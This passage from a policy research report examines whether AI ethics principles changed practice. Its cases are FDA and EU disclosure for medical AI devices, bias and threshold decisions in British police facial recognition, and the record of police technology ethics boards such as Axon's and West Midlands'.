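| Explainability | Reasons or highlighted regions for a result | 18 | 3% | 2% |

No summary covered all six, and about 65% of the 1,105 had evidence on none.

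There was no overall improvement over the five years. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles rose by 2% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among the 519, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%. Makers were therefore disclosing less about the seventh of the ten principles regulators had just advised them to follow, which is to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together.

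The rise in fairness reporting is the most encouraging result here. Makers usually supported these reports with results for separate groups of patients, which someone at the company had to analyze. This suggests a second-level change, in how some companies work. The summaries don't show whether a poor result for one group ever led a company to retrain its model, which would be a fourth-level change.

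A summary with little detail doesn't prove that the company did little testing, as Salih and colleagues acknowledge. The company may have tested the device thoroughly, shown the FDA the results and left them out of the public document. Most makers also have little need to disclose more. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 95% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 used a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product's summary was short, the company is under little pressure to write a longer one.

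Poor documentation has not led to an obvious wave of failures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices from 1995 to July 2023, found that 5.8% had been recalled, a lower rate than for non-AI devices cleared by the same route. But recalls happen only after somebody notices a fault, and a missed tumour may look like an ordinary human error.

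### European products

Europe is harder to study because it has no equivalent collection of public summaries, so researchers have to gather whatever each company chooses to publish. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a 2021 study by van Leeuwen and colleagues of 100 AI products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. Only 36 had any peer-reviewed evidence of how well they worked, and only 18 of those had evidence of at least some potential clinical benefit.

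*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, published in 2024, scored the public documents for 14 imaging products on intended use, development, ethics, technical validation and warnings for users. Vara scored highest, with 60.9% of the available points, and SenseCare Lung scored lowest, with 6.4%.

All of these products were legally on sale, so the law evidently allowed a tenfold difference in openness. The four products with no scientific publications had the four lowest scores. Most of what the public can learn about a product seems to come from research papers, which companies publish for scientific credit and marketing as well as from any commitment to transparency.

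### Testing a sepsis alert

Suppose a company offers Eastmoor, the invented hospital from earlier, software that warns nurses when a patient is developing sepsis. The company says the software catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients.

Eastmoor can't work out from those two figures alone how many alerts to expect. In the hospital where the maker ran its test, 10% of patients had sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, the alert caught 800 of the 1,000 with sepsis and wrongly flagged 900 of the rest, so 47% of alerts were right. At Eastmoor, only 2% of patients get sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients there, the alert would catch 160 of the 200 with sepsis and wrongly flag 980 others, so 14% of alerts would be right. With the same software, Eastmoor's nurses would get about six false alarms for each real one, and they might start to ignore the alerts.

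Eastmoor therefore needs some facts from the maker. No study has counted what makers of sepsis alerts publish, so the table uses figures for other medical AI as a guide. The counts out of 14 are for the European imaging products, those out of 1,105 are from Salih and colleagues, and the one out of 168 is from the study of devices authorised in 2024.

| What Eastmoor needs to know | Why | How many makers publish it |
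|---|---|---|
| What data goes in and what comes out | To connect it to the hospital's records | 14 of 14 |
| Share of cases caught and of false alarms | To have something to compare its own results with | 49 of 168 |
| How many patients in the data had the condition | To predict the number of false alarms | 5 of 14 |
| Where the data came from | To judge whether those patients resemble its own | 5 of 14 |
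| When the data was collected | To spot outdated treatment or record-keeping | 3 of 14 |
| How experts labelled the cases | To count sepsis in the same way | 3 of 14 |
| Results for different groups of patients | To know where to look for bias | 130 of 1,105 |

If the alert came as part of the record software and the FDA never reviewed it, there may be no public summary at all.

Eastmoor can make up for some of the missing facts by testing the model itself. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after surgery, recommends checking a model on patients from other places and later periods, and then running it silently. The silent phase shows whether the data arrives in time, how many alerts the model produces and how often they are right, before any nurse has to respond. Eastmoor can do all of this without knowing how the model works. The most important missing fact is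 the maker's definition of sepsis, because if Eastmoor counts cases differently, it can't tell whether poor results come from the model or from the difference in definitions.

Bias is harder to check. Of Eastmoor's 200 sepsis patients a year, suppose 20 are Black and the alert catches 12 of them, or 60%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so Eastmoor might have a serious problem or none. If 20 similar hospitals combined their records, they would have 400 such patients, and the range would shrink to roughly 55% to 65%, clearly below 80%.

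This probably explains part of the gap between system members and independent hospitals in the American survey. A small hospital can't run a useful bias test alone, however seriously it takes its ethics policy. It needs partners or the maker's own results by patient group, which only 12% of the FDA summaries include.

### Journal editors as gatekeepers

The European study found a link between publications and openness, so journals might succeed where regulators' advice had little effect. They have their own voluntary standard, CONSORT-AI, which extends a long-standing checklist for reports of clinical trials to cover AI. But editors can refuse to publish a paper that leaves items out, whereas breaking a charter rarely has consequences.

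That would be a good reason to expect better compliance, as long as editors insist on the checklist. The European comparison can't show whether they do, because companies with good results are more likely to run studies and submit them to journals. Products with papers would probably look more open even if no editor required CONSORT-AI.

The larger problem is that a trial checklist only helps when there is a trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on an MIT team that searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had let onto the market by December 2025. The team could link only 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward from the start. Twelve of those had a peer-reviewed publication, so even if every editor had strictly enforced CONSORT-AI, it would have applied to about one device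 in a hundred. Three devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or return to hospital.

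## Did police forces in England and Wales change how they used facial recognition and other AI?

In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs had information on how their national face-search software performed for different groups of people, and the results were bad. A year earlier they had endorsed their Covenant on AI, which centres on transparency and fairness. Their response to the results is the best evidence so far of whether the Covenant affects decisions.

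### What a match threshold does

In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and software compares it with photographs on file. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score is above a set level, called the match threshold.

Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, and 300 of the suspects have a photograph on file. The other 700 don't, so any face the software suggests for them belongs to the wrong person. The table applies error rates from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use for national searches.

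| Threshold | Suspects found (of 300) | Suspects missed | Searches that suggest only wrong people (of 700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 299 | 1 | 228 |
| 0.80 | 297 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 292 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 276 | 24 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes all 228 false leads and loses 23 real ones. At 0.85 the force avoids nearly all the false leads and misses only eight suspects. But the laboratory mostly used clear photographs. A blurred picture gets a lower score when compared with the right person, so with real camera footage a high threshold would miss more suspects than the table shows.

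### A fix that lasted a month

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take after an arrest. Forces have been able to search it by face since 2014. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) recounts that the government's biometrics commissioner, an independent watchdog, learned of the search function five days after it went live.

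The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software from the German company Cognitec. After an upgrade in 2021, searches rose from nearly 20,000 that year to 85,000 in 2022. Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before. They also found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, so officials had signs of bias before the Covenant existed.

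The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software in the winter of 2023. The first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024, according to a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the police chiefs' documents that the chiefs learned of the bias in September and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its order the next month. Ministers first heard about the bias that October.

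According to the documents, forces said that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". They were assuming that the lost leads were good, but nobody has published how many were. The change cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. If police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's, this would mean only about 15 in every 100 suspects were in the database. About 41 of every 56 searches that returned a possible match before the change would then have suggested only wrong people. Real pictures are less clear, so some of those 41 must have produced genuine leads. The council could have checked a sample of closed cases to find out how many before reversing its order.

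Forces kept using the software while its bias remained unpublished. In April 2025, the month the laboratory delivered its final report, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate wanted every force to run a picture through the database before closing an investigation. The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after the police chiefs learned of the bias.

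### The results by group

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex.

| Group | False match rate at 0.70 | False match rate at 0.80 | Correct match rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
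| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found Black suspects less often than white ones.

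A false match directly harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture and usually belongs to the same group. The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if suspects had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would be 29% of these people, although they make up 69% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and Black women 9%, compared with 1%.

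These figures probably understate the number of false matches in practice, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test set and so contains many more strangers who might look similar.

### The defence, and what happened to it

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reported that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Officials relied mainly on human checks. A trained operator looks at every possible match, an investigator reviews it, and police must find other evidence before acting. The police had reissued their guidance, and the Home Office had bought a new algorithm that forces could use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

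The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. Officials said in the summary that, at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was on file. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the large differences in false matches appear. This suggests that forces were using a threshold in that range.

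Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, responded the next day in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. APCC (2025), the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said police had used the software without adequate safeguards. It acknowledged there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

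The following month, a mistaken match led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that a database search had matched him with a burglar filmed in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Police held him for close to ten hours. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers had compared the pictures themselves.

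That answer undermines the defence, because a human check is supposed to catch false matches and here the officers approved one. It's unclear whether a higher threshold would have ruled out the match with Choudhury, because nobody has published his similarity score. His photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him.

The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and needs further inquiries. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. Some users had submitted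 pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These were failures of the checks that the Home Office had offered as the safeguard.

The other changes in 2026 were mostly minor. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that its audit of Leicestershire's retrospective searches found both good practice and points to improve. The Met updated its own policy on retrospective searches in March. The Home Office had expected to bring the replacement algorithm into use in 2026, but it was delayed. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers said that forces could start adopting it "from next year".

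### Why live cameras were different

Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and compares them with a watchlist of wanted people. Police also adopted it before anyone had settled the rules, but here a court intervened.

In 2020 the campaigner Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force's live use had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. Forces then paused live deployments for nearly two years, Wilding reports, while retrospective searches continued. (Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation, the campaign group Liberty, joined Bridges in the case.)

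The National Physical Laboratory then tested the live software, made by the Japanese company NEC, for the Met and South Wales Police. The results came out in April 2023, before the Covenant. Computer Weekly reports that at a threshold of 0.6, the software would falsely match one passer-by in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. ID Tech reports that the software was more likely to be wrong about Black people at 0.58 and below, and made no false matches at 0.64. Different companies' scores aren't comparable, so a threshold of 0.6 here is not necessarily laxer than 0.80 on the national database.

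The Met published its setting. Its statement, which Sims quotes in the trade magazine *Security Matters*, gives a correct match rate of 89% at 0.6 or above, along with the false match rate. Outsiders could therefore dispute the Met's claim that its system was free of bias. Pete Fussey, who had observed the force's early trials as an independent researcher, argued that the test had too little data to support the claim. He had a point, because a test that produces only a handful of false matches can't show whether they fall evenly across groups. Nobody outside government and the police could have had a similar argument about the national database in 2024.

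Police use of live facial recognition has since grown quickly. Forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition by March 2026. The High Court also rejected a challenge to the Met's live cameras in 2026, according to GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*. One of the two claimants was Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom officers had stopped after a false match. Both plan to appeal.

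A false match from live facial recognition is also easier to challenge, because it leads to a stop in the street and the person usually knows a camera was involved. Someone wrongly matched in a database search may never find out. Choudhury learned why police had arrested him only after he filed a complaint.

### Which pressure changed the setting?

The police changed the database threshold twice, and the Covenant doesn't seem to have been the main reason either time.

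The laboratory's findings prompted the increase. They were still secret, and the data regulator didn't know about them, so publicity can't have been the cause. Equality law probably mattered more than the Covenant. Public bodies already had a legal duty to consider equality, and the police chiefs' documents refer to the bias across "protected characteristics", a term from the Equality Act 2010. None of the passages that Wilding and Boffey quote mentions the Covenant.

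The Bridges case may have indirectly helped to uncover bias in the database software. The laboratory tested that software on photographs that the Met had collected in 2022 to test the NEC software. Without the court's ruling on live cameras, forces would have had less reason to pay for that kind of test, and the bias might have stayed hidden for longer.

The threshold came back down because forces complained about lost leads. The Covenant did little to prevent this, because it only obliges forces to give "due regard" to its principles. The chiefs could say that they had considered fairness, measured the drawbacks of improving it and decided that they were too great. The 15 months of silence are harder to reconcile with the Covenant's commitment to transparency.

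Upgrading the software may also have been a better option for the chiefs than either threshold. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says that upgrades since version 5.5 have greatly reduced bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but testing the newer version would have been an easy way to check. The Home Office instead had the laboratory test an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national system, according to its *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) page.

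The Covenant led to, or at least came with, more documents. In December 2025 techUK, a trade body for technology companies, listed it alongside a Responsible AI Checklist, a playbook for adopting AI and local ethics committees. It also noted that there were no national figures on how much AI the police had adopted. These documents are evidence of a change at the first level, an adopted text, and perhaps at the second, a changed organisation. On the database, the police reached the fourth level, a changed system, but only for about a month.

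### Seventy tools

Facial recognition gets most of the attention, but it is a small part of police AI. *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, June 2026) describes AI across criminal justice in England and Wales and was published with an interactive map of the tools. It draws on interviews with police officers, lawyers, officials, overseers and suppliers between May 2025 and January 2026. Northumbria University, which led the project, counts 70 tools, of which 27 are live and about 34 are in trials or pilots. The campaign group Statewatch, using the same project's data, counts 27 in trials and classes more than a dozen as "experiments" or unknown uses.

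Some of the tools resemble the risk scores that other forces have dropped. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case to score how likely a person is to reoffend, much as Durham did with HART until 2021. Lincolnshire Police use CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation. About 40% of the 70 tools use generative AI for tasks such as summarising documents. Evdoxia Taka, one of the researchers, warned that a generative tool could add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger.

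The researchers found benefits from AI in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and officer welfare, where forces had matched a tool to a clear problem and evaluated it properly. Their main criticism was that the "human in the loop", the principle that a person reviews what the AI produces and answers for it, is often followed in name only and gives false reassurance. The inspectorate's report on face searches, published five months later, describes the same weakness in one system.

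They also warn that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right. For example, if a redaction tool makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 documents and staff who expect mistakes catch 90 of them, ten remain in the published documents. If a better tool makes only ten mistakes, but staff trust it and catch none, ten still remain. The problem can grow when the output of one tool feeds another, because the next tool may build on a mistake that nobody noticed.

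The evidence on human review comes mainly from interviews, which can show how officers work with a tool but not how often a review fails. The inspectors' findings and the Choudhury case make the interviews more credible. The researchers' 26 recommendations include independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition, and compulsory public registers.

### The register and the law

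The government had already promised a public register in its January 2026 plan for police reform. PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, is to run it. In the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, ministers promised a first version by the autumn, and police chiefs repeated the promise in the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. There was still no sign of the register in early December.

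When the register appears, it should tell the public what each tool does, why police use it, what risks they have identified and how they deal with them. That would be more information than the Council of Europe's register of court tools offers. But according to the Home Office's June factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the register is expected to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so forces could leave out details that they consider sensitive for investigations or for a supplier's business. The government "expects" chief constables to complete it and says it will act if they don't, but doesn't explain how. PoliceAI will test tools, but chief officers will still decide whether to use them.

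A register's contents also depend on what forces count as AI. In response to a freedom of information request for a list of its AI tools, Avon and Somerset Police limited its answer to "standalone AI-enabled products and platforms". It named Microsoft's Copilot Chat and three other products. The list omits Qlik Sense, which the force describes as a way to visualise demand and trends but the Northumbria project classes as a tool for predicting risk. A register using the force's definition could be accurate and still leave out the software that people would most want to know about.

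Legislation is further away, though the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to a consultation that closed in February, sets out plans for it. Police would have to use independently tested technology and follow a legal code of practice, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. This would make parts of the Covenant binding. But as of 17 November the government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The commissioner, William Webster, supports the plans but wants to know which safeguards will be in the law itself and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. A week later the Home Affairs Committee's *New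 inquiry* (2026) announced a separate parliamentary investigation into police technology.

A legal duty to test for bias would not have prevented what happened in 2024, because the Home Office did have the software tested. The software produced no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.90, but forces preferred a different threshold, which caused the problem. The new algorithm also has settings at which it treats groups alike, so the code of practice will have to specify whether police must use them and who can approve an exception.

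## Could ethics boards stop a police technology?

In 2024, Britain's police chiefs reversed the higher threshold for face searches without giving the public or the data protection regulator a chance to object. Some police forces and suppliers have set up ethics boards to hear from outsiders before they make decisions like this. Three boards have left enough of a record to judge. One advised Axon, the American company that dominates the market for police body cameras. The other two advise West Midlands Police in England and London's City Hall.

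### How an advisory board works

An ethics board gives advice, and somebody else decides whether to follow it.

| | Axon's board (2018–2022) | West Midlands committee (since 2019) | London Policing Ethics Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The company | Chief constable and police and crime commissioner | City Hall |
| Looks at | Products in development | Mostly projects from the force's data lab | Among other things, the Met's trials of live facial recognition |
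| Publishes | Reports, but not on secret products | Most papers and minutes | Reports |
| Who decides | Axon | Chief constable | The Met |

Axon chose the first members of its ethics board, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board suggested later members. Each member could take $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join.

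Members of Axon's ethics board signed agreements to keep products confidential during development, and they had to stay silent about any product Axon then dropped. They could therefore talk the company out of a bad idea without the public knowing, so the public record may understate their influence.

The West Midlands committee is more open. Its members are volunteers with backgrounds in data science, law, human rights and other fields. The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, provides its secretariat. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee can recommend approval, minor or major changes, or rejection for each project. It can also ask for more information or advise on whether to continue a policy already in use.

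The West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee told the British government that the chief constable and commissioner had promised to respond publicly if they disagreed with its advice (*'A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation': Response to Consultation*, 2023). But the committee can't insist on its advice, start its own investigations or audit what the force does afterwards, as its chair explains in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022).

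### Axon agrees to wait

In June 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on body cameras. Before that could change, the board said, the technology would at least have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, either for its cameras or for the service where police store their footage.

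Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its body cameras, according to *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, an announcement by the Policing Project, the New York University group that staffed the board. The board had asked the company to stop developing the technology, but the company's own promise was narrower. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said only that the company would "not be commercializing" face matching on body cameras "at this time". Axon continued to research it in the laboratory.

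Smith may also have already been inclined to wait. On a call in August 2018, ten months before the board reported, he said the technology was not accurate enough for operational decisions (Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*). The board, which Axon had created that spring, might have influenced him, but it had met only once. It probably contributed most by turning a business judgment into a public promise, which a company can't drop quietly.

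Nine members claimed other successes for the board in their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), including Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They had an interest in presenting their work as worthwhile, but they were resigning in protest and so had little reason to flatter Axon.

### The armed drones

The board broke up over drones carrying Tasers, Axon's electric stun weapons. After more than a year of discussion, it voted 8 to 4 in spring 2022 against a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. Members thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a pilot would need.

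A few weeks later a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan, which the board had never considered, to place armed drones in schools and public buildings and link them to surveillance cameras. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the members first, as the board's operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan.

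MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith had argued the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He also said that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. That defence is weaker because he had not put the new plan to them before announcing it.

The vote had not stopped Axon, but the resignations did, at least for a while. Resigning in public was probably the members' strongest means of pressure, and they could use it only once. That September the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive. The Markup found in 2023 that Axon had removed the old board's reports from its website and that the new council had published none there. By then Axon had bought a drone maker and still described armed robots as a long-term opportunity, although it had shipped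 no Taser drones.

### Face matching in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025, almost six and a half years after the pledge, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face matching on Axon body cameras with up to 50 officers. According to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado, the software compared recorded faces with two lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or armed, and the other had 724 people with serious criminal warrants.

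The trial had some safeguards. According to Edmonton Police Service's announcement, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), the software ran in "Silent Mode", so officers got no alerts while on duty. Trained staff checked the possible matches later, and police were to delete the still images afterwards. A false match was therefore unlikely to get anyone stopped in the street. But a silent trial can't show whether alerts make officers safer, which is the main reason police gave for wanting the technology.

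Smith (2025) writes in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon resumed because the technology had become much more accurate, rules for overseeing it were clearer, police wanted it, and surveys showed public support for some uses. He calls the trial "early-stage field research" and "not a launch", and mentions insights from the new advisory council.

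Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside scrutiny. He told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea in itself, but that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither police nor suppliers should make this decision alone. The Edmonton pilot can be compared with several requirements his former board set out in 2019.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | Edmonton, December 2025 |
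|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across groups | Smith reported big improvements; Axon conceded that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits before development | Police and Axon were using the trial to look for benefits |
| An open, democratic process before any force adopts it | The police commission raised no objections in September; police announced the trial the day before it began |
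| No tool that users can customise completely | Each force sets its own watchlist; humans must check every match |

Smith could fairly reply that the third requirement applied to adopting the technology, not to testing it. Edmonton police made a similar argument to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, who received their privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. The force thought it didn't need her approval for a trial, but she disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

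More details emerged in 2026, mostly from internal documents obtained by the broadcaster CBC. The face-matching software came from the Israeli company Corsight AI, which Axon had declined to name. A fault had stopped the matching for a week, and police had asked for three more weeks of testing, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Essex Police, in England, had earlier paused its use of Corsight's software after a test indicated possible bias.

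Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the commissioner was still reviewing the project in April, four months after it began. The chair of the police commission said police would report on the trial before taking any further action. Kate Robertson, a lawyer who studies police algorithms, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

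Axon's other products also moved towards persistent, real-time surveillance, which members of its old board had warned against for years. In 2026 the company introduced Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to spot possible incidents (*Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026*, 2026).

### West Midlands: small changes and one clear rejection

The West Midlands committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. Thirteen came from the force's own lab, four from a national police data project and one from the Home Office. Members often asked for more information, especially about what officers would do with a prediction.

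In July 2020, the ethics committee advised against a national model called Most Serious Violence, which predicted who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. The model did not go ahead. Its precision was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would not have committed such an offence. Police might have visited many of these people at home because of the prediction.

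*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) quotes a police interviewee who said they had shelved the model "partly" because of the committee. The interviewee said the team had also found an error in the code, and that the model's real accuracy was much lower than the figure first presented. The error might have ended the project anyway, but committee members had been objecting even to the higher figure.

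The lab dropped another project on its own after trying to predict violence from reports of community tension and finding no usable link. Committee members praised the lab for this, according to minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020). The committee did not stop this project, though staff who expect hard questions may be quicker to give up weak ideas.

The system that changed most clearly was a model that scores known offenders on their risk of serious crime. Members worried about bias, so the lab removed records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said that this did not reduce the model's accuracy. Members also objected to using data on people whom police had suspected but never charged. The lab left it out, but in 2022 it proposed adding the data because offender managers already used it and it might improve decisions. The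 lab and the members were still discussing this in mid-2024. By then, an internal evaluation had found that offender managers made little use of the model's predictions.

Interviewees disagreed about how much the committee mattered. One police representative couldn't recall ignoring any recommendation. Another complained that finished tools sat unused because staff wrongly thought they needed the committee's permission. A committee member said it was hard to see whether the advice made any difference. The researchers found no public document that systematically recorded whether the force had followed the advice, so it is hard to count how often members got the changes they asked for.

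Both studies need some caution because Oswald chaired the committee while leading them, and ten of the 26 people interviewed for the second were committee members. Oswald acknowledges the conflict in the first paper. The researchers also reported the committee's weaknesses, such as how little its members learned about tools after launch. The minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) begin with the chair asking whether a senior police officer would attend future meetings.

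The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a chatbot that the force put on its non-emergency phone line. After panel members raised concerns, the chatbot began telling callers that they were not talking to a person and gave them a way to reach one. Members also reviewed a model that estimates whether people who have already been victims or perpetrators of stalking or harassment will go on to commit or suffer a crime that causes serious harm. They worried that it might produce too many errors and asked to see it again after further development. This is the panel's own account, but a caller can check the chatbot change by ringing the number.

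### London's five conditions

The London panel published its final report on live facial recognition in May 2019, a month before Axon's board reported. As Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) sets out, it wanted police to deploy the technology only if:

1. the benefits to public safety outweighed any public distrust;
2. evidence showed that it would not create gender or racial bias in police operations;
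3. someone had assessed and authorised each deployment as necessary and proportionate;
4. operators understood the risks and their own accountability;
5. the Met and the mayor's policing office had strict guidelines.

Police Professional's *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment* reports that the panel also advised against more trials until it had reviewed two independent evaluations. This advice required little of the Met, which had already finished all ten of its trials. The Met started using the cameras operationally in early 2020.

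The second condition is the easiest to check. The Met's best evidence on bias, the disputed National Physical Laboratory test, came out in April 2023, three years after operational use began.

The first condition is harder to judge. British police made about 1,300 arrests with live facial recognition in two years, according to the Associated Press, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway, or whether the arrests outweighed any loss of trust. On the last three conditions, the Met has now published rules, and its High Court win in 2026 suggests that they are legally adequate, unless an appeal succeeds.

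The panel was not trying to end the use of live facial recognition (LFR). *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias* (Walawalkar, 2019) quotes its view that the ethical problems "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". The panel's conditions may have encouraged the Met to write better rules, but the 2020 South Wales court case gave the Met a stronger reason to do so.

### Is a six-year delay a success?

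These cases fit the view that boards can delay or reshape a technology, but rarely hold it back once it improves or police want it badly enough. Axon returned to face matching when Smith judged it accurate enough. The West Midlands lab asked again for the suspect data it had left out. The violence model is the best counterexample, but it didn't work, so nobody had much reason to bring it back.

The strongest reply is that Axon's pledge held for six years, which is a long time. Axon is the main supplier of body cameras in the United States, and the pledge kept face matching off its cameras while the software was at its least accurate. It also gave legislators time to act, and several US states and dozens of cities moved to restrict police use of the technology. If Smith is right that police forces wanted face matching in 2019, Axon resisted some demand from its own customers.

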